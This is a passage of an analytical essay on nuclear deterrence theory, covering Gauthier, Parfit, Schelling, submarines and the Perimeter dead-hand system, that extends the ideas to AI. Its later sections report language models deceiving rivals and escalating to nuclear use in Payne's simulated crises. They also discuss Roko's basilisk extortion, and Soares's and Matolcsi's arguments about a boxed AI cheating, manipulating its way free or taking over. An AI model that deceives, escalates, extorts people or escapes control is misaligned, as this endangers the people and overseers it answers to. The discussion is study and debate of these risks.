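Gauthier tried to remove the difficulty in a 1984 paper, *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality*. MacIntosh (1991), in *Retaliation Rationalized*, sets out Gauthier's argument in steps. Nobody can rationally intend to do something irrational. Intending to retaliate is rational if it is the best way to prevent an attack. So retaliating must be rational too, even though it only adds to the harm. The president need not reconsider after the attack, because she allowed for the possibility that deterrence would fail when she adopted the policy.

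The same premises can lead to the opposite conclusion. MacIntosh reports Mark Vorobej's objection that the best disposition to have after an attack is a peaceful one. By Gauthier's own standard, retaliation is then irrational. If nobody can rationally intend to do something irrational, the president can't rationally intend beforehand to retaliate.

David Lewis (1984), in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*, argues that forming an intention today to retaliate tomorrow can be right even if retaliating is wrong, because they are separate acts. Unfortunately, forming the intention may cause the retaliation. Brams and Kilgour think Gauthier's calculations make sense only if a precommitment ensures that the defender will carry out the threat. The attacker certainly needs to know whether she will, but Gauthier's argument is about what she would have reason to do, and she might not do it.

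Ten years later, in *Assure and Threaten* (1994), Gauthier retracted his defence of deterrence. He argued that it is rational to keep a costly commitment only if you end up better off than if you had never made it. Drinking the toxin meets this condition, since a million dollars and a day's illness are better than neither. Gauthier therefore thinks you should drink it, and can sincerely intend to.

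Threats usually fail the test. In Gauthier's example, two farmers share the upkeep of a lane. One plans to stop helping because he knows the other needs the lane and will maintain it alone. The other threatens to let it fall apart. If the first farmer stops helping anyway, the second can either do all the work or carry out the threat and lose the lane. Losing the lane would leave him worse off than if he had never made the threat, so carrying out the threat would be irrational. Because he knows this in advance, he can't sincerely make the threat.

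In the toxin puzzle, you are asked to drink the toxin only after the plan has made you rich. A country has to retaliate only if its threat has failed to deter an attack, and by then it has learned that making the threat was a mistake, even if it seemed sensible at the time.

Gauthier allows for threats that belong to a wider policy, such as a firm's policy of starting a price war with any competitor that cuts prices. If the policy has earned the firm 50 over the years and one price war costs 15, the firm is still 35 ahead, so it is rational to fight. This reasoning doesn't extend to what Gauthier calls an apocalyptic threat, which would bring utter disaster on the person who carried it out. No past benefits could make up for that, so a rational person can't sincerely make such a threat, even if making it would probably have saved her. Whether nuclear retaliation is apocalyptic depends on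 how much the defender still has to lose. Retaliation might pass Gauthier's test for a country that has already lost everything, unless that country cares about people elsewhere.

Parfit (2001) attacks Gauthier's earlier views in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, which Parfit had finished by 1994. In his example, a castaway's companion tries to enslave him by repeatedly threatening to explode a bomb. Neither man can hide what he is like, so the castaway turns himself into someone who ignores threats. This works until the companion, in a momentary lapse, threatens to blow them both up unless the castaway gives him a coconut. On Gauthier's original view, it is rational for the castaway to keep the coconut and die.

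Gauthier's next version let people abandon a disposition that had made their lives worse. Parfit replies by supposing that ignoring threats once saved the castaway's life. The disposition has then been good for him overall, so under the revised view he should still act on it and die, even if a rescue party has just landed on the beach. A third version would make it rational to act on a disposition only while having it is still an advantage. This would let the castaway live, but it would no longer support retaliation, because a disposition to retaliate stops being useful once an attack has happened.

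Gauthier had also argued that anyone who accepts a policy of deterrence must accept the acts it requires. Parfit replies that the policy doesn't require them, because the intention to retaliate deters the attacker and retaliation itself would only be an unwelcome side effect. This seems right as a point about rationality, but it does little to help a president whose adversary is good at forecasting. If Parfit convinces her that retaliating would be irrational, and she always acts rationally, the adversary can predict that she won't do it. She then has a strong reason to give up control of the decision.

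An updateless president would retaliate without such a device, for the same reason that she would take one box in Newcomb's problem. Suppose a policy of retaliating reduces the chance of an attack from 10% to 1%, and an attack does 100 units of harm. The policy prevents 9 units of harm on average, and she has a 1% chance of having to carry it out. It is worthwhile unless retaliation would do more than nine times as much harm as the attack. But if some attacks would happen by accident whatever her policy was, retaliating against those does harm with no deterrent benefit.

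Lewis thinks the paradox has nothing to do with actual nuclear deterrence, because nobody in command could know that retaliation would achieve only vengeance. The president would know that many bombs had exploded, but not how much of her country had survived or how many enemy missiles were still unfired. A counterattack might save lives by destroying some of those missiles. In Lewis's view, she can deter an attack just by intending to strike back if doing so might serve a good purpose. This is plausible, since an attacker with 20 to gain and 200 to lose can be deterred without being sure that she would retaliate. But she also needs some weapons left and enough time to use them.

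### A strike faster than the reply

Let A be the attacker's gain from a first strike and D the damage that retaliation would do. Let s be the chance that the defender can still retaliate after the strike, and r the chance that someone then gives the order. Retaliation deters the attack if

A < s × r × D.

With A = 20 and D = 200, s × r has to be above 0.1 to deter the attack. A hesitant country with well-hidden missiles might have r = 0.2 and s = 0.9. The attacker then expects to lose 36 from retaliation and doesn't strike. If a country is certain to retaliate when it can, but has only a 5% chance of being able to, the attacker expects to lose only 10 and strikes. More resolve can't help the second country, because r is already 1. If s is below A/D, no commitment to retaliate will deter the attack.

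In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Albert Wohlstetter warned that a country can't take its ability to retaliate for granted. Its forces have to operate reliably in peacetime, survive the attack, receive the order, reach enemy territory, get past the defences there and destroy their targets. If each of these six stages has a 90% chance of success, the chance that all six succeed is only about 53%. If each has a 70% chance, the overall chance is about 12%, barely enough to deter the attacker in the example.

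A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States. Satellites can detect the launch almost at once, but officers then need several minutes to assess the warning and reach the president, and several more to send out her orders. She may have ten minutes or less to decide. A missile fired from a submarine near the coast can arrive in about a quarter of an hour or less, and might hit the capital before her briefing is over. The attacker can therefore lower s by killing the people who could order a launch or cutting their links to the crews, even if some of N's missiles survive. It may correctly predict that N is determined to retaliate and still attack, because N won't be able to.

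When striking first has such an advantage, each side also has to worry that the other will strike first. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asks whether two rational players who understand their situation could become more likely to attack just by thinking about each other's fears. He compares them to an armed householder and an armed burglar who meet at night. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave quietly, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to.

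Suppose that a country loses nothing in peace, 100 if it is struck first, and 30 if it strikes first, because some of the retaliation gets through. If both sides attack at once, each loses 65 on average. Striking is then better only if the country puts the chance of being attacked above about 46%. If a first strike would destroy nearly all of the other side's missiles, so that the country would lose only 5 by striking first, the threshold falls to about 10%. If both sides protect their missiles so well that striking first would mean losing 90, the threshold rises to about 95%.

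A small fear can grow if neither side knows how nervous the other's leaders are. Suppose that 5% of possible leaders would attack whatever happened. Another 10% would attack if they put the chance of being attacked above 4%, another 20% if they put it above 12%, and another 30% if they put it above 30%. The first group makes the chance of an attack 5%, which is enough to alarm the second group and raise the chance to 15%. That alarms the third group, which raises it to 35%, and then the fourth, which raises it to 65%.

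Since deterrence depends on the missiles that survive, having fewer of them can make an attack more tempting. Schelling notes in *The Strategy of Conflict* that surprise attack can reverse the usual answers about disarmament. Suppose a country needs 100 surviving missiles to retaliate effectively, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying its target. To reduce a force of 200 to 100, the attacker has to fire 200 missiles. Reducing a force of 400 to 100 takes 800, two at each target, and reducing a force of 800 to 100 takes 2,400, three at each target. Two countries with 200 missiles each are therefore on the edge of being able to disarm each other, while if they had 800 each, either would have only a third of the missiles it needed.

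### Submarines, warning systems and a dead hand

Submarines make speed much less important. Britain keeps at least one of its four missile submarines at sea at all times, where an attacker would struggle to find it. Each new prime minister handwrites a letter to each submarine's commander, saying what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. The letters stay in a safe on board. An attacker could kill the prime minister within minutes and still face retaliation weeks later, because she made the decision before the war began.

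Only the prime minister knows what the letters say, and officials destroy them unopened when she leaves office. Kavka's country N feared that spies would expose a bluff, but a prime minister can write "do not retaliate" without telling anyone. The submarine still deters an attacker who thinks a different instruction is likely enough. The attacker could only discover the bluff by predicting what she would write, which she may have hinted at in years of speeches.

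The main danger is that the crew might wrongly conclude that their country has been destroyed. If they lose contact with the shore, they have to work out whether there has been a war or just a radio fault. One test is reportedly whether the BBC is still broadcasting. A British crew can also fire without receiving a code from the shore. This prevents an attacker from disarming the submarine by destroying headquarters, but it leaves fewer safeguards against a mistaken launch. The commander does, however, have plenty of time to check.

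Under a policy of launch on warning, a country fires its land-based missiles before the incoming ones can destroy them. This raises s even for missiles in known silos, provided the warning arrives in time and someone acts on it. But the president has to make an irreversible decision within minutes, based on satellite and radar data.

Suppose a warning system never misses an attack but gives a false alarm one day in a thousand. On an ordinary day, when the chance of an attack is one in a million, only about one alarm in a thousand is real. In a crisis, when the chance of an attack is one in a thousand, half of all alarms are real. So a false alarm is most dangerous when both sides are already frightened. A country that sees its rival preparing to launch on warning has another reason to be frightened.

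Such alarms have happened. In 1979, data from a training exercise got into American warning computers and looked like a huge Soviet attack. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real first strike would have involved far more than five. Schelling's *Meteors, Mischief, and War* calls for forces that can survive an attack and don't have to "go off like a match in a fireworks factory" when the warning lights flash.

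The Soviet Union built a third kind of device, Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand, which came into service in the mid-1980s. By most accounts, the leadership could switch it on in a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and it lost contact with the high command, authority passed to a small crew in a deep bunker. The crew could launch rockets that would fly over the country and broadcast firing orders to any remaining missiles.

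Perimeter protects the order to retaliate from an attack that kills the leaders, though some missiles still have to survive. It can also reduce the pressure to act on a doubtful warning. A leader who sees five missiles on a screen can switch the system on and wait, knowing that his death wouldn't prevent retaliation. But once the system is on, an earthquake, a nuclear accident or a broken cable might look like part of an attack. The crew in the bunker is the last safeguard against that mistake, and a fully automatic version wouldn't have a crew.

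The Soviet government didn't announce Perimeter, and the Western public learned of it only in the 1990s. An American planner who had never heard of it would have based his estimate of s on the weakness of the Soviet command, so Perimeter couldn't have deterred him. In the 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet leader plans to announce a doomsday machine on the following Monday, and an American bomber sets it off before then.

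Even while it was secret, Perimeter might have made the Soviet leaders calmer. That is a good reason to build such a system, but not to hide it. A country can reveal that the system exists without revealing where the bunker is, just as Britain publicizes its submarines but not their routes. If it reveals too much, an attacker may learn how to disable the system.

A country considering any of these devices has to compare the attacks it would prevent with the accidental wars it would cause. If a deliberate attack and an accidental war would be equally bad, a device that adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of accidental war each year is worth having only if it reduces the yearly chance of attack by more than that. It can't do so if the adversary's yearly chance of attacking was already below one in a thousand. It also can't deter an accidental launch, and an automatic system might respond to one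 exactly as it would to a deliberate attack.

### Language models in a simulated crisis

People may find a nuclear threat more credible if it is automated, because humans then have less control over whether to carry it out. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) mentions experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz that suggest this. In Payne's own study, three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises.

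On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal of what it would do and a private action. The two didn't have to match, so Payne could compare the models' signals with their actions. The models sometimes deceived each other by signalling one thing and planning another. Threats more often led the other side to escalate than to comply, and when both sides were highly credible, the conflict escalated faster. No model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, though some reduced the level of violence.

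These results count against the idea that being believed is enough to deter an opponent, at least among these models. But a model in this game can promise to retaliate and then choose something else on the same turn. The game therefore tests whether models keep their promises, and can't show what would happen if one of them had a submarine or a Perimeter system. Both sides also move at the same time, so neither can see the other commit before choosing its own move that turn. The models also forecast each other from past behaviour, without access to each other's programs.

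Payne also simulated accidents by randomly replacing some actions with more aggressive ones. Only the player whose action was replaced knew it was an accident, so the opponent could mistake it for a broken promise. This is realistic, but it means that not every mismatch between a player's signal and its action was a deliberate deception.

The study covered only 21 games, spread over three models and seven scenarios, so it is hard to know how far the results would apply to other models or crises. The models' behaviour also depended heavily on time pressure. Claude beat GPT-5.2 in all three of their games without a deadline and lost all three with a deadline. GPT-5.2 seemed passive when it had unlimited time, but became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when it was about to lose at a deadline. An adversary that had studied it only in games without a deadline would have badly misjudged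 what it would do in games with one.

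## Threats from a future AI that models people in its past

The language models in Payne's crises could see what their opponents had done so far. In July 2010, a LessWrong user called Roko described a threat from an AI that doesn't exist yet, so it can't send the threat or be observed. The AI would be powerful and well-meaning, and would do so much good that it would want people to have created it as early as possible. It might therefore punish those who had seen it coming and hadn't given all their spare money to help create it. Anyone who worked this out in advance would have a reason to donate now.

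According to LessWrong's wiki entry *Roko's basilisk*, Roko meant this as an argument against building such an AI. A basilisk is a legendary reptile that kills with a glance, and the argument got this name because Roko thought the AI would mainly go after people who had thought about it. Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned the topic for several years, which made it famous. He later said that he had never believed Roko's version, but was afraid that some variant might work and saw no benefit in spreading it.

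The entry reduces the idea to two programs, Alice and Bob. Alice lives before Bob. Bob does things Alice likes if she left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she didn't. If Alice knows Bob's program exactly and is certain that he will exist, she has a reason to leave him the money, even though he can't communicate with her. In the timeline of the threat game, her response now comes first and his snapshot of her comes last. Alice also has to predict Bob, because no letter arrives and she can learn of the threat only by working out what he will do.

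### Resolving late to ignore it

The standard answer is that Alice should never pay, because then Bob has no reason to be a program that punishes her. The advice on LessWrong is to commit credibly never to give in to any blackmailer. A participant in a 2026 forum discussion argued that whether this kind of extortion works is a choice, because people who give in to it create the incentive for it.

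The discussion began when the user Horosphere asked for one clear reason to dismiss the threat. The main objection to the standard answer was that people aren't programs and can't bind themselves to a decision. Someone who resolves to ignore the AI may lose their nerve later. They may also have followed the threat's logic to the end before hearing the advice to commit, and by then it might be too late.

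People certainly can lose their nerve, but they are still safe if their chance of eventually paying is below the AI's capitulation threshold.

The worry about being too late is weaker here, because the AI hasn't modeled anyone yet. If a woman reads Roko's argument and decides a few days later to ignore it, any AI that models her will do so years afterward, and its model will include her decision. Her resolve is therefore an ordinary precommitment, which even a CDT agent can approve of. The trading agent in Retro Blackmail was worse off because its old copy already existed when it got the chance to change.

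Her resolve is therefore as good as one made in childhood, except for any money she sent on Tuesday. An AI with only Tuesday's records might misjudge her, because it would lack the best evidence of how she responds to threats, which is what she did afterward. One could also say that the AI came first in the order of reasoning, as a driver can in Chicken, because she thought about its commitment before making her own. But that matters only if thinking about it leads her to give way.

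### What the AI would gain by punishing anyone

The AI might have no reason to punish people even if they were easy to frighten. In a 2014 reply quoted on LessWrong, Yudkowsky pointed out that once the AI exists, punishing people uses resources and can't change what they did. An AI that follows causal decision theory (CDT) would therefore not punish them.

The AI might rewrite itself first, but a participant in the 2026 discussion noted that this wouldn't restore the threat. The AI would adopt Son-of-CDT, so people who made their choices decades before the rewrite would have nothing to fear from it. The objector replied that the AI might have adopted a different theory before it became powerful. That is possible, so the threat depends on the AI considering itself bound by what people expected before it existed.

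Even an AI that models people in its past would rather have them believe in the punishment than use resources to carry it out. Yudkowsky thought this was a serious obstacle. The AI has a reason to follow through only if those people would have noticed that it wasn't going to.

The threat game can show how many people must see through a bluff before punishing is worthwhile for the AI. Let h be the share of people who would help an AI that really will punish refusers, and b the share who would help one that is bluffing. Compared with bluffing, really punishing gains the AI G(h − b) per person and loses it C(1 − h). Take G = 20, C = 5 and h = 0.3. If people could see through every bluff, b would be zero, and the AI would gain 6 and lose 3.5 by punishing. If people can't tell a bluff from a real threat, b is also 0.3, so the AI gains nothing and still loses 3.5. The AI breaks even when b is 0.125,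 which means that nearly six in ten of those who help would have refused if it had been bluffing.

For this kind of blackmail to work on people, they would have to tell apart two versions of an AI that nobody has designed yet, which differ only in what they do long after everyone has made their choice. People today are nowhere near able to do that. Yudkowsky wrote that nobody on Earth, including himself, knew enough to set themselves up for such blackmail even if they tried.

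The objector's best reply was that nobody needs to understand the AI's whole mind, because the argument for punishing people is short and a human can follow it as well as a superintelligence can. But the AI could follow the argument, see that people had found it frightening, and still punish no one. To rule that out, a person would have to know that nothing else in the AI overrides the argument, which requires understanding the rest of its mind. The objector answered that if the AI can discard the argument, the human was wrong to think it sound. This is true, but it gives the human another reason to doubt the argument.

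It is also unclear what the AI would want people to do. Roko's AI wanted donations to reduce the risk of human extinction, while the version under discussion in 2026 wanted people to speed up AI development. Many people would call these opposite instructions. If two possible AIs are rivals, one might punish people for helping the other.

The objector didn't accept that such possibilities cancel out here, though they arguably do when a stranger promises or threatens miracles. Somebody probably will build a very powerful AI, and almost any AI would prefer to exist. But each would prefer that it be the one to exist, and making one more likely makes its rivals less likely. If there is a 1% chance of an AI that punishes people who didn't help it, and a 0.9% chance of a rival that punishes those who did, helping lowers the risk of punishment by 0.1 percentage points. If the rival's chance is 1.1%,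 helping raises the risk by the same amount. Nobody can estimate either chance even to within a factor of ten, so nobody can tell which is larger.

A few months later, Horosphere was still unpersuaded and guessed that nobody knew of a very strong counterargument. According to LessWrong's entry, no one has worked out formally what a world without successful blackmail would look like, so there is no proof that the threat is empty. But a threat is worth obeying only if it is likely as well as terrible, and this one requires an AI with an unusual decision theory, people who can tell when it is bluffing, and some way of knowing what it wants.

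### Can people bind a later AI?

Some people hope that the same reasoning could work in humanity's favour. They suggest that people could commit now to a bargain or threat, and that a more capable AI would later go along with it because it understands decision theory. Soares (2022), in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, argues that the AI wouldn't.

In Soares's example, people have locked up an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. They offer to release it if it will leave them half of the reachable universe. Soares expects that it would manipulate them into releasing it, but sets this aside. The bargain then works only if their decision to release the AI depends on what it will really do afterwards. Suppose they study its code, understand some of it, and estimate a 50% chance that it will keep its word. They expect a quarter of the universe on average,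 which sounds better than their prospects with the next AI, so they let it out. They would also have released an AI that was going to cheat, because it would have looked the same to them, and it would have ended up with twice as many paperclips.

This is like a version of Newcomb's problem in which someone fills the opaque box, or doesn't, without predicting anything. In that version, even an FDT agent takes both boxes.

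Suppose people would release an honest AI with probability r and a cheating one with probability t. Once released, an honest AI gets half the universe and a cheating one gets all of it, so an AI does better by being honest when t is less than r/2. For example, if people would release 80% of honest AIs, they have to catch more than 60% of the cheats to make honesty the better choice. People who are safe from Roko's AI because they know too little about it therefore also know too little to bargain with this one.

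A smaller demand makes the test easier. If people ask for a share x, the AI does better by being honest when t is less than (1 − x)r, so people asking for a millionth of the universe would need only a very slight ability to spot cheats. Soares expects the AI to refuse even a request for a single star system. It would have to be extraordinarily sure that the people's decision hadn't depended on its honesty, but it could study how they decided and see that they had looked for signs of honesty in the wrong place. Soares compares the evidence it would need to about 75 coin tosses, which doesn't seem like much for an AI with a star's worth of resources at stake.

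Soares thinks that people who could understand an AI's mind well enough to make the bargain work would hardly need it, because they could use that understanding to build an AI that was good to them unconditionally. This may go slightly too far, since checking a design can be easier than inventing one. But people would still have to check that the AI was promising what they wanted, which Soares considers already a large part of the problem of building a good AI.

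Threats work no better. People might vow that, if any of them survive and the AI hasn't cooperated, they will run many copies of it and make them all miserable. This puts humanity in the position of Roko's AI, and the AI can answer as Alice did. Soares adds that people who make a threat because it might work have already lost, since they would have no reason to carry it out once they knew it had failed. Soares strongly suspects that the AI would ignore even people stubborn enough to carry out the threat anyway, because giving in would encourage others to make themselves equally stubborn.

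*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, argues that once an AI is superintelligent, people can't punish it for breaking its word, so the AI has no practical reason to keep it.

Noosphere89 (2022), replying to Soares in *Logical Decision Theories*, expected slower progress. Noosphere89 gave only a 2–3% chance that the first human-level AI would rapidly improve itself beyond human understanding, and thought that keeping an AI in a box would be easier than Soares supposes. People would then have time to develop ways of getting an AI to reveal what it knows, which they could use to tell an honest AI from a cheating one.

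This reply keeps Soares's condition and adds a prediction that people will be able to meet it. Slow progress would help, because for some time people could inspect AIs and switch them off, which would give those AIs ordinary causal reasons to behave well. But the bargain concerns what an AI does once it no longer has to fear people. A method that works on today's AI would have to reveal what a much more capable successor will choose.

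Noosphere89 also argued that an infinite universe contains infinitely many humans and hostile AIs, so the two sides should have equal bargaining power and split everything evenly. A commenter objected that dividing one infinity by another has no definite answer, and that any sensible way of weighting the two sides could make them unequal. The objection seems right, so the case for a bargain depends on reading the AI.

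In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi (2024) proposes a plan that doesn't require people to read the AI before they release it. If humanity survives and spreads through space, its descendants would run many simulations of societies about to build advanced AI. Whenever a simulated AI took over but left its humans in peace, the descendants would give it ten real planets. An AI that takes over in the real world can't be sure it isn't simulated. If it spares humanity, it loses one planet if it is real and gains ten if it is simulated, so a paperclip maximiser should spare humanity if it thinks the chance of being simulated is above one in 11.

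Soares argued that an AI would easily recognise the real world, but Matolcsi answers that this applies to simulations people could run today, not to those run by a civilisation that controls whole galaxies. The proposal is also not a threat, because an AI that fails the test can still live out its time on a server. Soares has also suggested that humanity's fate may already be close to settled. If survival was never a serious possibility, there will be hardly any descendants to run simulations. Matolcsi replies that the chance of survival should be estimated from an earlier point, say 200 years ago, when the outcome was more open.

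The descendants would also have to keep the promise. They would owe the ten planets only after they had survived, when paying couldn't save anyone in their own world. Roko's AI would have the same difficulty with its punishments. Matolcsi personally promises to pay, and published the proposal mainly so that a future AI would find it and take the promise as evidence. The AI would still have to predict whether people like Matolcsi would pay, but it would probably be much better at predicting them than they are at predicting it.
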